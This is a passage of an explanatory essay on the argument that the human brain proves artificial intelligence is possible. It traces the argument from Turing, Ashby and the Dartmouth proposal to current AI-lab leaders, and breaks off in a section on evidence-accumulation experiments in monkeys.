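# The Human Brain as Proof That Artificial Intelligence Is Possible, and the Dispute over What Brains Compute

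## What the argument from the brain claims

The argument from the brain is that people can build intelligent machines. The human brain is a physical thing that thinks, so physical things can think, and perhaps people can make another one out of different parts. Scientists and philosophers, including the computing pioneer Alan Turing, have reasoned this way since the 1940s, and some heads of AI laboratories still do. One of them is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He also uses the brain as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind.

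Hardly anyone doubts that brains are intelligent, but people disagree about what this proves. The claim that physical things can think is much weaker than the claim that a computer can think, and weaker still than the claim that a company with a large budget can make a thinking computer. How well the brain supports the stronger claims depends partly on what a brain does when it thinks, which is itself deeply disputed.

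### What an existence proof settles

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. For example, plants need nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, but they cannot use it in that form. Fertiliser factories turn it into ammonia, which plants can use, at several hundred degrees and more than a hundred times normal air pressure. Bacteria in the roots of clover do the same job in cool soil, which shows, without any theory of chemistry, that the conversion does not need all that heat and pressure.

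The bacteria in clover roots prove that nitrogen can be fixed without high heat. Biologists have known about them since the 1880s, yet fertilizer factories still fix nitrogen at high temperatures. The bacteria do not prove that a low-temperature process would work in a steel vessel with an iron catalyst, or that anyone will find one worth paying for.

### The premises

Written out, the argument from the brain looks like this:

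1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. Human brains are physical systems, whose parts obey the laws of nature.
3. People can, in principle, build a device that reproduces whatever in a brain's working makes it intelligent.
4. So intelligent machines are possible.

Premise 1 is unclear unless "intelligent" is defined. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the prospects for machines smarter than people, Chalmers (2010) proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces or would produce. By that measure, a machine that did everything a good physicist does at work would be intelligent, whether or not it was conscious. This leaves the real question of machine consciousness unanswered, but it is the right measure for anyone who wants to know what machines will be able to do.

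The case for premise 2 comes from biology. Chalmers argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts. The brain's most important parts are neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one cell makes a pulse in the next more or less likely. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and vastly more synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly synapses pass signals on. To reject premise 2, a critic has to claim that something non-physical changes what neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical but finds little evidence for this stronger claim, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

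The argument depends most on premise 3. *The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes the bluntest objection to this premise. It argues that a thing's existence does not prove that it could have come about in any other way. On this view, the human brain does not prove that people could grow a brain in a vat, let alone write software that thinks.

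This objection is logically correct, which is why the argument needs premise 3, but it is weaker as a reason for doubt. Anyone who accepts the first two premises and rejects premise 3 has to believe that intelligence depends on some feature that forms in every pregnancy but that people could never build by any means. Such a feature may exist, but the objector should name a candidate. It isn't enough to say that intelligence has only ever arisen one way, because the same was true of flight when only animals flew.

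### Three conclusions of rising strength

Line 4 is a modest conclusion, because "machine" there covers anything people build, including something they grow from living cells. Those who cite the brain usually want a stronger conclusion, and each stronger conclusion requires another premise.

The weakest conclusion, that some built device could be intelligent, needs only the premises above. Some of the fiercest critics of AI accept it. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program could understand anything merely by running. But Searle answered "obviously, yes" to the question of whether a man-made machine could think, so long as its makers duplicated the causes at work in a brain. Searle held that only experiments could settle whether a different chemistry would also work. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that brains exploit quantum processes that no step-by-step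 procedure captures. Chalmers argues that if Penrose is right, engineers could try to build devices that exploit those processes too.

A stronger conclusion is that a digital computer could be intelligent. A digital computer computes by changing symbols step by step according to fixed rules. A program is a list of such rules in a form that a machine can carry out. In the 1930s Turing described an idealised device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. He proved that some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes when given a coded description of that machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. This is why one laptop can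 serve as a calculator, a chess opponent and a typewriter.

Turing proved that a universal machine can imitate any *Turing* machine. His proof doesn't show that a computer can imitate the brain, even if the brain is a machine, because it doesn't cover every kind of machine. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the claim that a universal machine can imitate any machine a "myth" and quotes several eminent philosophers who repeat it.

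A machine that no computer can match is logically possible. Copeland's example is a device that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. These times add up to two moments, so the device completes infinitely many steps within that time and can answer questions that no Turing machine can. Nobody has built such a device, and nothing known about neurons suggests that they work that way. Whether real physics permits any machine that can compute more than a Turing machine is still an open question.

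The encyclopedia article *Computation and the Brain* says that the brain's behaviour must follow some mathematical function, though only in a "very abstract sense". This does not help much either, because most functions have no program. One can put all possible programs in a numbered list, but there are too many functions for any such list to cover.

So the stronger conclusion needs an added premise that a program can reproduce, closely enough, whatever in the brain's working matters for intelligence. The match need not be exact. The LessWrong post notes that no computer can perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another. A simulated double pendulum still swings the way double pendulums do, although its motion diverges from that of any particular real one. Similarly, a simulated brain could diverge from its original within a second and still be just as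 intelligent. Chalmers accordingly defines emulation as simulation detailed enough to reproduce *approximate* patterns of behaviour. Even Searle grants that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, and denies only that the simulation would thereby understand anything.

If only behaviour counts, this conclusion is easy to reach. A human life is finite and the senses have limited precision, so a person can undergo only finitely many different histories of sensation. A table could pair each history with a sensible response, and a very simple program that looked up responses in it would behave like a person. But the table would need far more entries than the visible universe has atoms. Showing that a computer could behave like a person therefore establishes very little if the computer can be any size.

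The conclusion that matters in practice is that people could build an intelligent machine with resources they can obtain. That conclusion requires two further premises, one about running the machine and one about finding its design.

For the computation to be feasible, there has to be some description of the brain, or of intelligence, much coarser than a list of atoms. The software writer Noah Topper puts the brain at trillions of trillions of atoms and, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* (2023), calls a simulation at that level totally infeasible, which is surely right. A simulation of neurons and synapses would need far less computation, and a program that reaches the same behaviour by another route might need even less. But Turing's theorem does not show that the coarser description leaves out nothing essential, because that is a claim about brains.

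On finding the design, Chalmers's version of the argument includes the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain "before long", by which he means within centuries. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Much has happened since, but having a big enough computer still doesn't mean knowing what to run on it.

### What a working example limits

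A working example shows that a thing is possible and also sets an upper limit on what it requires. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, consists mostly of water, fat and protein, and runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. So intelligence does not require rare metals, a power station or a device the size of a building. The limit applies to learning too, since a newborn brain becomes an adult one with about two decades of ordinary experience.

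These are upper bounds, since the argument does not imply that the brain is the smallest or most energy-efficient device that would work. The brain had to grow from a single cell, run on whatever food was available and fit through a birth canal. A designer without those constraints might do better.

The ceiling, though, applies to devices that work the way brains do, and extending it to computers takes another step. Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on how large a computer human-level AI would need, treats the amount of computation in a human brain as a good upper bound. That is reasonable if there is such an amount and a computer performing that much computation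 could do the same work. If there is no such amount, the brain's 20 watts cannot be converted into a figure in FLOP/s.

A working example puts no upper limit on the effort needed to find the design. The clover bacteria have been available for study for well over a century, and they put an upper limit on the temperature needed to make ammonia, but not on the years of research. Natural selection produced the brain through a search that took hundreds of millions of years and an unknown number of animals.

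People might try to skip the search by copying a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it, but they would still have to learn which details to keep. Another approach is training, which produced today's leading AI systems. Programmers write a system full of adjustable numbers and expose it to examples or tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve performance. Training moves much of the search from people to machines, but the brain's existence does not show how long the search will take there either.

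### Four accounts of what brains do

Much of the argument depends on which features of the brain a builder would have to reproduce. There are four different accounts of what those features are, though some are compatible.

On the answer-finding view, the brain takes in data and computes solutions to problems, such as how far away a branch is or what a sentence means. Thinking then requires only good procedures and enough capacity to run them.

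On the aimless view, brain activity has no built-in goal or question to answer. Neurons simply respond to one another, and any purpose their activity has comes from outside, through natural selection, training or surroundings.

On the rationalising view, conscious reasoning mostly justifies choices that other processes have already made. People then confabulate, meaning they sincerely give false accounts of their own reasons.

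On the non-computational view, no running program can reproduce what the brain does. Some who hold this view think a different kind of artefact might be able to.

The accounts differ on what makes building an intelligent machine hard. If brains find answers by computing them, a builder can use a count of their operations to estimate roughly how large a computer would suffice, but must still discover the procedures, or better ones. If the brain's activity is aimless, there may be no hidden master procedure to discover, and the hard part could be supplying the right training and surroundings. If people form their reasons after making their choices, asking experts how they think and writing down the replies is a poor way to design a mind. If no program can produce intelligence, faster computers don't bring intelligent machines any closer.

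Topper's article explains why this matters with an argument he drew from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the least surface area without calculating it, while a computer may need a lot of computation to find the same shape. If brains are like bubbles, and produce intelligent behaviour by their physical nature without computing it, then we cannot infer from their existence how much computing the same behaviour would take. Topper eventually rejected the argument because he decided that he did not understand what it meant for a bubble to get its shape "for free". There is also reason to doubt that brains compute just as laptops do. The *Computation in Physical Systems* entry points out that a computer can model a river or a rock without the river or the rock being a computer. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*,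 replies that people can build a genuine computer out of virtually anything, so brain tissue could qualify, but concedes that the claim needs empirical criteria for what counts as computing.

Even if Topper's first argument were sound, it would show only that we don't know whether artificial intelligence is possible, not that we should be pessimistic about it. Planets do not calculate their orbits, but astronomers predicted those orbits with pen and paper centuries before anyone had a computer.

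## How the brain has been used as evidence, from Turing to today's AI laboratories

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1655 that reasoning is a kind of computation, but for almost three centuries nobody could say in any detail how a brain might compute anything. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts gave the first mathematical answer in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They started from the "all-or-none" character of nerve cells, which means that at any moment a neuron either fires or stays silent. A firing neuron can therefore represent a true statement, and a silent one a false statement.

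A model neuron of this kind fires when enough of the neurons feeding it have just fired. Suppose neurons A and B both feed neuron C. If C needs two incoming pulses before it fires, it fires exactly when "A and B" is true. If one pulse is enough, it fires when "A or B" is true. A connection that stops C from firing supplies "not". These pieces are enough to build any circuit in ordinary logic. McCulloch and Pitts showed that logic can describe the behaviour of every such network, though networks that contain loops require additional logical tools. They also showed that any logical expression meeting certain conditions describes the behaviour of some network.

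McCulloch and Pitts also found a result that bears more directly on whether people could build a brain from different parts. They showed that many of the choices among plausible assumptions about how neurons work make no difference to what networks can do. For every network that obeys one assumption, another network obeys a rival assumption and gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. This suggests that a builder could ignore a good deal of biology, but the theorem is about model neurons. Real neurons also change their connections as they learn and respond to chemicals that spread through whole regions of the brain. No theorem about the model shows that an engineer could leave those things out.

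### Replacing a man piece by piece

In 1946, while he was still designing an early computer called the ACE, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that "producing models of the action of the brain" interested him more than the practical uses of computing (quoted in Greif 2018, *The Action of the Brain*). He added that one computer might be enough, because it could in theory model any other machine without a change to its design, if its memory held a suitable set of instructions.

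Two years later, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that a "great positive reason" to believe that thinking machinery was possible was that people could already build machinery to imitate any small part of a man. A microphone imitates the ear, and a television camera imitates the eye. Engineers could also make fairly accurate electrical copies of nerves, but Turing saw little point in this and compared it to building cars that walk on legs.

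This is an argument from the parts to the whole. If a machine part can replace each piece of a person, then perhaps machine parts can replace all the pieces together, without anyone needing a theory of intelligence. The argument is good against anyone who thinks living tissue is special, because they should be able to say which piece has no substitute. But a microphone does only the easy part of hearing, which is turning sound into an electrical signal. The hard part is working out from that signal that somebody is asking for the salt. Copying any one neuron is also a much smaller job than learning how billions of them connect.

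Turing knew that building a machine with both a brain and a moving body would be an enormous job. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's account of the 1948 report in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), Turing thought the brain might be too big to fit inside the body and have to operate it from a distance, and that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough. So he proposed to start with parts of intelligence that need no body, especially games and code-breaking. The report also describes networks of randomly connected units that training could organise, but his argument that machine intelligence was possible did not depend on them.

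### The radio lecture of 1951

Turing gave his fullest version of the argument from the brain in a talk on BBC radio in 1951. Newspapers had taken to calling computers "mechanical brains", and most scientists thought this was a stunt. In the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing defended the newspapers, up to a point. His reasoning goes like this:

1. A digital computer is universal, in the sense that it can replace any machine of a certain very wide class. It cannot replace a bulldozer, a steam-engine or a telescope. It can replace any rival calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results.
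2. To make the computer imitate such a machine, a programmer has it calculate what the machine would do in given circumstances and print the same answers.
3. Real brains are "a sort of machine".
4. So a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

Turing sometimes puts the conclusion more strongly and says that the programmed computer "will also be a brain". The steps above support only the weaker conclusion that the computer's outputs would match the brain's. Searle later raised the question, about programs in general, of whether matching outputs are enough for thinking or understanding.

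Turing claims only that a universal machine can imitate machines of a certain class, and he acknowledges that putting the brain in that class "involves several assumptions which can quite reasonably be challenged". His argument therefore does not rely on the belief, which Copeland calls a myth, that a universal machine can imitate every machine.

The first of these is that a brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. Turing treats this as nearly trivial, since he is talking about brains and not feet or jaws, but it is less trivial than he suggests. His lecture describes machines that receive data and print answers, which is how the answer-finding view assumes thinking works. Most of a brain's output, however, is instructions to muscles and glands, and usually isn't a response to a question. The argument still works if we drop the word "answers". The pulses that arrive and leave along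 nerves are data in the relevant sense, and the computer only has to produce the right outgoing pulses for the incoming ones, whether or not they solve a problem. Turing uses the language of the answer-finding view, but his conclusion could be true even if brain activity has no aim.

The next assumption is that calculation can, in principle, predict what a brain will do. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do this calculation. He also mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington, who held that quantum mechanics makes the prediction impossible even in theory. Turing did not answer Eddington directly, but later in the talk, while discussing how a machine could seem to have free will, he suggested something that could serve as an answer. One could connect the computer to something unpredictable, such as a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. The computer would then be as unpredictable as a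 brain and, like the simulated double pendulum, would not have to match any particular original.

That deals with chance, but it is still hard to know what to calculate. Brooks gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have a complete map of how they connect, but as of 2018 nobody could simulate how they produce much of the worm's behaviour. This is weak evidence that worms do something no computer can do, and much better evidence that a wiring diagram leaves out facts that a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is.

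Turing also assumed that the computer would have enough storage and speed. He thought the machines of 1951 might well be fast enough but probably had too little storage, and that imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the most advanced of its day. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* had put that computer's storage at about 165,000 binary digits. A hundred times as much is roughly two megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

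Two megabytes was only a minimum. In 1950, Turing had thought that by about 2000 a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (128 megabytes, by Brooks's conversion) could do well in a typed conversation in which a questioner tries to tell it from a person. Ordinary home computers had about that much memory in 2000, so Turing was close to right about the hardware. But programs that could pass for people arrived more than twenty years later, and they needed far more memory than he had estimated.

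The assumption Turing took most seriously was that we could write the program. He said that imitating a more complicated brain requires a larger computer, but it doesn't have to be a more complicated one, because all the extra complication goes into the program. He compared this to two men writing their autobiographies. The man with the more eventful life needs more paper and has to take more trouble over what to say. Getting the paper is a technical or financial problem, but working out what to say is a more fundamental one. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain is like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no knowledge of the subject.

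Turing agreed with critics that nobody knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, but he was inclined to believe somebody would find out. The brain's existence was not evidence of when that would happen. His 1950 paper had suggested that about sixty people could write the program in fifty years, which Brooks works out as 3,000 programmer-years. Turing based this on his own rate of about a thousand binary digits a day, at which a billion digits would take a million working days. The estimate covers only the time needed to write out the program, and assumes the programmers already know what to write.

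Turing argued that a machine can do things its programmers don't understand, because they can give orders without knowing what will come of them, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. People often quote Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century about a planned mechanical computer, in support of the opposite view. Turing thought that programming a machine to think would be a lot like teaching.

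### Ashby's genes and von Neumann's components

Ashby had a biological reason to agree with Turing about this. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) took it as fact that the nervous system behaves adaptively, hypothesised that it is a mechanism, and tried to show that the two are compatible. He distinguished reflexes, which the genes determine in detail, from learned behaviour, for which the genes supply a mechanism that then adapts itself to whatever environment it encounters.

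A human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses. The genome is therefore far too short to list the strength of each synapse, and every human brain ends up much better adapted than its genetic instructions could have specified. If genes can build a brain without understanding anything, our failure to write down how thinking works is a poor reason to say we can't build a machine that thinks.

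Ashby made the same point about machines in a paper on whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an editor's introduction to several of his papers, summarises his answer as yes, provided that the machine can use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the engineer together with the environment that taught it.

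In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby tried to explain how this could work. He argued that having ideas is easy and choosing among them is difficult, so he treated intelligence as the power to select. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they spell out every wrong equation just as readily, and the air has no way to select the correct ones.

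A person can also set off a much larger selection than the one they make themselves. Suppose a man hesitates between two plumbers and tells his secretary which one to ring. His choice between the two is one bit of selection. His secretary then picks the number out of a directory of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. Ashby had built a device, the homeostat, that did something similar. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles strayed from the centre, the device tried new settings from a random stock of about 300,000 combinations until the needles returned to the centre and stayed there. Ashby provided the stock and the test, but did not know which combination would pass.

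Ashby himself raised the objection that such a search could take forever. He calculated that looking through every possibility for the best next two moves in a chess position could take nearly a billion billion years, even at a million possibilities a second. His main reply was that many problems can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred settings each, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. But if each component can be tested on its own, only 100,000 trials are needed, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby conceded that one has to study each problem directly to know how long it will take, so one would have to study intelligence itself to learn whether it can be divided this way. The genes show that a builder doesn't need to know the finished design, but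 they don't show that a good learning mechanism can be found quickly, since natural selection had an extremely long time to find theirs.

Greif points out that Turing wanted to model the brain with a program that calculates what it would do, while Ashby wanted a physical device organised like an adapting animal. They agreed that the brain is bound by the same rules as machines. Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) argues that people and computers both show intelligence by selecting appropriately, and that neither can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

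The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first generation of computers, took it for granted that the brain is a natural computing machine and used it as evidence of how one might compute with poor components. His short book *The Computer and the Brain*, unfinished when he died and published in 1958, compares neurons with electronic switches. Neurons are much slower, but a brain has vastly more of them than any computer then had switches, and they work at the same time. They also seem to transmit quantities with low precision. Because small errors pile up in a long chain of calculations, von Neumann concluded that the brain probably does not work through long chains as computers do, and that its internal language must differ a good deal from ordinary mathematics.

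### The Dartmouth conjecture

The proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name barely used the brain as evidence. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation on 31 August 1955 to pay for a summer of work on the subject at Dartmouth College. The proposal, as Brooks reproduces it, rests on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Brooks remarks that it does not define human intelligence or give an argument that machines can have it.

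The Dartmouth conjecture neither implies Turing's premise nor follows from it. Turing needed the brain to be a machine whose behaviour one could calculate. That could be true even if nobody ever managed to describe learning or imagination precisely, because a programmer might copy the neurons without understanding them. The Dartmouth conjecture requires a precise description of intelligence itself, which could be possible even if brains were impossible to simulate, because another kind of intelligence might be easier to describe.

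The difference affected what researchers did next. If you believe the conjecture, the natural plan is to describe some feature of intelligence, such as proving theorems, and write a program that fits the description. Much of the research over the next three decades followed this plan. If you are more impressed by the brain, or by Ashby's genes, it is natural to build something that learns. The proposal allowed for both approaches, and its topics included how "neuron nets" might form concepts.

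The proposal was bolder about hardware than Turing had been. It allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Brooks notes that those machines had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory for programs and data. It now seems very unlikely that better programs alone would have got far with so little. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite view to the proposal's, that progress in AI is limited mostly by hardware. Turing had used the brain to argue that thinking machines are possible, and in 1998 Moravec used an estimate of its processing power to predict that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s.

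### Critics and neural networks

In the 1960s and 1970s, the argument from the brain became mainly a reply to people who said AI could not succeed. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, a journalist's account of the field, reports that Minsky once called the brain a "meat machine", and offers this as a sign of how sure AI researchers were that thought is computational. In a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, Minsky wrote that there is no reason to suppose machines have limitations that people do not. He was directly answering philosophers who thought that theorems about the limits of formal systems put the human mind beyond the reach of machines. If people are machines, any limit that applies to all machines also applies to people.

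That is a good reply to anyone who says that machines *as such* cannot think, but it doesn't address the objection that the programs of 1967 were not on the way to thinking, which is roughly what the more effective critics were saying. Hubert Dreyfus could agree that the brain is a physical object and still doubt that it works by following rules. The existence of brains doesn't show that a theorem prover reproduces even a small part of how they work.

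In the same textbook Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He was wrong, and nothing about the brain supports that date. But it is easy to slide from believing that artificial intelligence is possible to believing that it is near. Someone who is certain that a thing is possible, and is making progress on what looks like the same thing, may feel that only the details are left. McCarthy was more careful when Johnson met him in 1984. He wanted to make programs that "can do anything intellectual that human beings can", and thought this might take as long as genetics took to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA, about a century. He also thought one brilliant idea might be enough.

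By then researchers were also starting to use the brain to argue for a particular method of building AI. In the 1980s researchers known as connectionists returned to networks of simple neuron-like units. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman put forward one of their arguments, which was based on timing. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, and a person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. The AI programs of the day took vastly more steps to do far less, so the brain must be doing a great many things at once.

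The timing argument is persuasive as a claim about brains but weaker as advice to engineers. An electronic computer performs each step about a million times faster than a neuron, so it can do in sequence what the brain does in parallel. Engineers could still learn from the argument that a highly parallel design *can* work, which was worth knowing when many people had given up on such designs.

They had given up partly because of a book. In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that certain simple neural networks cannot do certain simple tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Papert retells the connectionists' version of events as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman whom a jealous sister sends to kill Snow White. People read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, Papert writes,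 but it "really demonstrated something much less than this". The serious limits applied to networks with one layer. An existence proof is most useful in a case like this, where it shows that an impossibility result must have a gap. Anyone who regarded the brain as a network of neurons had reason to suspect one in 1969, because a proof that *no* network could be intelligent would also have proved that people aren't intelligent.

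Papert was unhappy with the revival of connectionism. He thought connectionists and programmers were both making the mistake of supposing that because all of a person's knowledge sits in one brain, one universal mechanism must explain all of it. He compared this to explaining a tiger's stripes by explaining how life began. The origin of life is part of the tiger's history, but it doesn't explain how a tiger looks. Similarly, everything in the mind could be made of neurons, and neurons could still explain very little about the difference between playing chess and falling in love.

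I think Papert's point is right about explanation but matters less for construction. Understanding chess and love may take two theories, but one learning mechanism and a lot of experience might be enough to build a machine that can do both, as they apparently were for Ashby's genes. The brain does not prove that any particular mechanism will do this, though, and the editor wrote in the preface to the issue that connectionism had by no means won everybody over.

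### The AI companies

The people who build today's leading AI systems, which run on large neural networks, still cite the brain. In a 2014 talk, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, gave a sharper version of the timing argument. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, long enough for a neuron to fire perhaps ten times. Sutskever concluded that ten layers of neurons must be enough for the task, and that a big artificial network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. His argument supports a fairly specific method. It assumes that artificial neurons are close enough to real ones, and that training can find the right connections, which the brain's speed does not show.

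Sutskever has more recently made a broader version of the argument. In his speech when the University of Toronto honoured him for his work on AI on 6 June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025), he said that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things, as The Decoder reported. This is Turing's argument without his list of assumptions. The conclusion follows if "computer" means something that a universal machine can imitate, but critics dispute whether the brain is a computer in that sense. If the word only means something that processes information, the conclusion needs more support. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), which presents a general theory of evolution, moves just as quickly from the claim that brains are computers to the claim that commercial computers can do everything brains can. It does repeat Turing's main reservation, that nobody yet knows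 how to build and program computers well enough to do some of the more remarkable things.

Hassabis uses the brain to show that general intelligence is possible, and also to decide when someone has built it. In the conversation with Manyika, he says we won't know for sure that a system is fully general until it can match everything we know the brain's architecture can do. One test he suggests is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass that test, and no single person has done everything the greatest artists, scientists and philosophers did between them. Hassabis sets the standard this high because they all had the same kind of brain, and he counts their achievements as evidence of what it can do.

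Hassabis also calls the brain an approximate Turing machine, which in theory could learn anything computable. That claim goes further than Turing's theorem, which shows that a universal machine can run any program it is given, but not that it can find the program for itself. Hassabis adds that limited time, memory and information force any real system to specialise to some degree.

The brain's example also helps explain the mission of Hassabis's company, which Fortune (2026) quotes him describing as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". It would be odd to spend billions on a problem that might have no solution, and the brain is a reason to think this one does. As Papert's objection suggests, it is a weaker reason to think that intelligence is a single problem. It also doesn't show which method will work, as Hassabis acknowledges. He thinks today's models will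 be part of any future AGI, but calls it an open empirical question whether making them larger will be enough.

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that engineers should take from biology the list of problems that any adaptive system has to solve. It contrasts this with perhaps the most common view, that biology's advantages lie in its machinery and engineers should copy it. The paper points out that evolution produces adaptive behaviour with whatever is available, whether a nervous system or a single cell. On this view, a machine needs neither living neurons nor a resemblance to the human brain. This seems right, but the list doesn't tell engineers how to solve the problems, and copying appeals mainly to people who don't have a solution.

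Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to revive neural networks, spent decades looking to the brain for ideas about how machines could learn. By 2023 he was also using AI to think about the brain. In *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a talk to language researchers, he proposed to speculate about how the brain could implement something like a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He had also begun to say that digital systems might learn better than brains. Many copies of one digital model can each learn something different and then pool what they have learned by sharing their connection strengths, while people have to explain things to each other in words.

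## The view that the brain is a computer that finds answers

Hinton's comparison treats brains and digital models as two ways of taking in data and learning to give better answers. Much of neuroscience assumes this view. It is easiest to defend for problems with a right answer that somebody can check, such as how tall an object is or which way it is moving. If the brain solves such problems by computing, its mistakes should be those a good procedure would make with the same imperfect data. The brain should also keep track of the quantities the procedure needs along the way. Experimenters have found some evidence of both.

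### The problem, the procedure and the hardware

In the early 1980s the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure.

Addition, for example, is the problem of getting from two numbers to their sum. One procedure works through the columns from right to left and carries a digit whenever a column overflows. Another starts at the first number and counts up. Both turn 7 and 5 into 12, but adding five million by counting takes five million steps, while the column method needs only seven columns. Either procedure can run on fingers, gears or transistors. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies a video game chip in which small circuits each add one column of binary digits and pass on the carry.

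Someone who knows what problem an adding machine solves, and by what procedure, can build one without copying an existing machine. If the brain is similar, AI developers can ignore its cells and learn from the problems it solves, and perhaps from how it solves them. The neuroscientist Romain Brette doubts that the brain's procedures can be separated so neatly from its cells. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) points out that engineers design a computer so that the physics of the chip does not interfere with the logic of the program, and nobody designed the brain that way. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can discover the brain's own procedures without studying its cells. It matters less to AI developers, who can use a different procedure to solve the same problem.

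### Monkeys judging moving dots

In one often-repeated experiment, a monkey watches a patch of dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together, left or right, and the rest jump about at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at a target on that side. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, two rhesus monkeys could answer whenever they liked. When about half the dots moved together, the monkeys made no errors and took less than half a second on average. When almost none did, their accuracy was close to chance and they took more than a second.

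A good way to solve this problem is to add up evidence over time. Suppose each brief glimpse gives a number, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward. When the dots drift slowly to the right, the numbers average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so a single glimpse is almost useless. As glimpses are added, the average total grows in proportion to their number, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of their number, because independent errors partly cancel. After 100 glimpses, the total averages 10 with a standard deviation of 10. After 400, it averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, so it very probably has the right sign. A sensible procedure is to keep a running total and decide when it reaches a set level on either side of zero. Raising the level makes decisions slower and more accurate. Turing's wartime codebreakers used much the same method to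 decide whether two enciphered messages matched.

This model fits both the monkeys' choices and the time they took. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* describes a further check, in which the experimenters added a tenth-of-a-second pulse of weak motion at a random moment on half the trials. The pulses influenced what the monkeys chose and when, as expected if the monkeys were adding each moment's motion to a total.

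Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct the eyes, behave much like the running total. Each responds to one part of the visual field. Before the monkey looks there, the neuron's firing climbs, and faster when the motion is stronger, according to the review *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*. Just before the eyes move, firing reaches about the same level however strong the motion was, as expected if the decision ends when the total hits a limit.

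The pattern also changes sensibly with the task. In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, researchers recorded 70 neurons, half of them while the monkeys had to be fast and half while they had to be accurate. Early in the trial, firing was about 15% lower when accuracy mattered, so it had further to rise. The pattern appears with stimuli other than dots, too. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* reports that the firing of 207 neurons in two monkeys tracked evidence summed over a sequence of separate stimuli.

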